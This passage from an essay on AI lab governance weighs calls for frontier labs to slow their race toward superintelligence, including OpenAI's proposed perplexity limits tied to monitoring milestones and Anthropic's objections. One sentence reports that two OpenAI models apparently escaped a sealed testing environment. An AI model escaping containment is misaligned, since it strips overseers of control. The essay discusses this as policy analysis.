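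As Lipton's remark suggests, the structure protects the founders from the people most likely to make them reckless but doesn't make them answerable to the people they put at risk. The public does not choose the trustees, and the rules allow amendments to the trust's powers. Formal power may not be enough in any case, since the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 couldn't keep him out. Saunders, who was working at OpenAI then, came away trusting neither the old board's ability to govern nor the good faith of the company's leaders.

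### Working to end the need

A company could be candid, open to inspection, generous and accountable, and still be racing to build superintelligence in ten years. Soares thinks this would be the worst failure. He says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition, or whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He is confident only that anyone who takes responsibility for building superintelligence also has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

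This argument is powerful because it works whether or not one thinks Anthropic should exist. Someone who accepts every premise of the case for joining has the most reason to accept Soares's conclusion, since by her own account she is doing something terrible only because others leave her no choice. The weak point is the word "everything". Taken literally, it would require a founder to use all of the company's resources for lobbying, and she would then lose the influence that made her lobbying effective. It is more reasonable to ask that she try about as hard to end the race as to win it, and that she accept terms that would make her lose the lead.

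Saunders's principles make the demand more specific. Anyone in a race should write down what would make them stop and plan how they would do it, such as by moving staff to products and to making existing models more reliable. They should check how close their competitors really are, so as not to "race your own shadow". And they should try negotiating even if they expect to fail, because trying is a small burden compared with racing and not trying guarantees failure. When he left OpenAI, he could see almost no serious attempt to do any of this, though he later gave partial credit for one that achieved nothing.

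*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a sealed testing environment (Fortune, 2026). Of the 1,134 signatories on a copy of the list made on 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Anthropic had about 5,000 employees by November, so roughly a tenth of its staff had signed.

On the other hand, the draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating that autumn contained nothing on pacing. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. That could plausibly explain a delay of a few weeks, but Anthropic had been saying since 2023 that it would prefer a slower transition, so it had had time to think about what a law to slow things down might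 look like. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wants the company to immediately stop working on AI that improves itself and push for a law that makes its competitors do the same.

OpenAI's own proposal came on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits measured by perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. By OpenAI's figures, the logarithm of its models' perplexity on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the number of options fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, developers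 would not push perplexity below an agreed level until their methods of monitoring AI had reached a specified milestone.

Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they want limits on how far AI can exceed human ability, which developers could relax as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

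In emails to Musk in 2015, Altman treated the arrival of AI as something nobody could prevent. He now says he would refuse to build one kind of AI whatever the circumstances, which is the sort of stopping condition Saunders asked for. But the promise doesn't specify who decides when control is about to be lost, and a company that has just spent a fortune on a model will find it easy to conclude that it isn't about to lose control.

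Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but raised two problems with using perplexity as the measure. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores aren't comparable. Perplexity also covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers who reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, and Kaplan thinks that path might be more dangerous. His example was two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same logarithm of perplexity, about 0.904. They score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and all of that difference came from later training.

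His objections are sound, but they are also convenient, since a company that doesn't want a limit can always find fault with how it is measured. OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest, because it chose a measure that it had tracked privately since 2019 and that its rivals had never had to publish. A limit can still work when both companies are self-interested, as long as someone else does the measuring. Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier, while Kaplan's post proposes evaluators who would work inside the developers. As a compromise, such evaluators could test every company's models on the same secret text and also track reinforcement learning, with a limit on each measure.

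The two companies could start on this within weeks, without waiting for Congress, although they might need assurances about antitrust law. Covering the whole frontier would require Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers to join, and any of them could refuse. If Anthropic and OpenAI agree on a common test and invite the others, they can claim far more credibly than in September that they have changed the circumstances. But it will be fair to ask whether either company wanted a common measure if they are still arguing about the right one several models from now.
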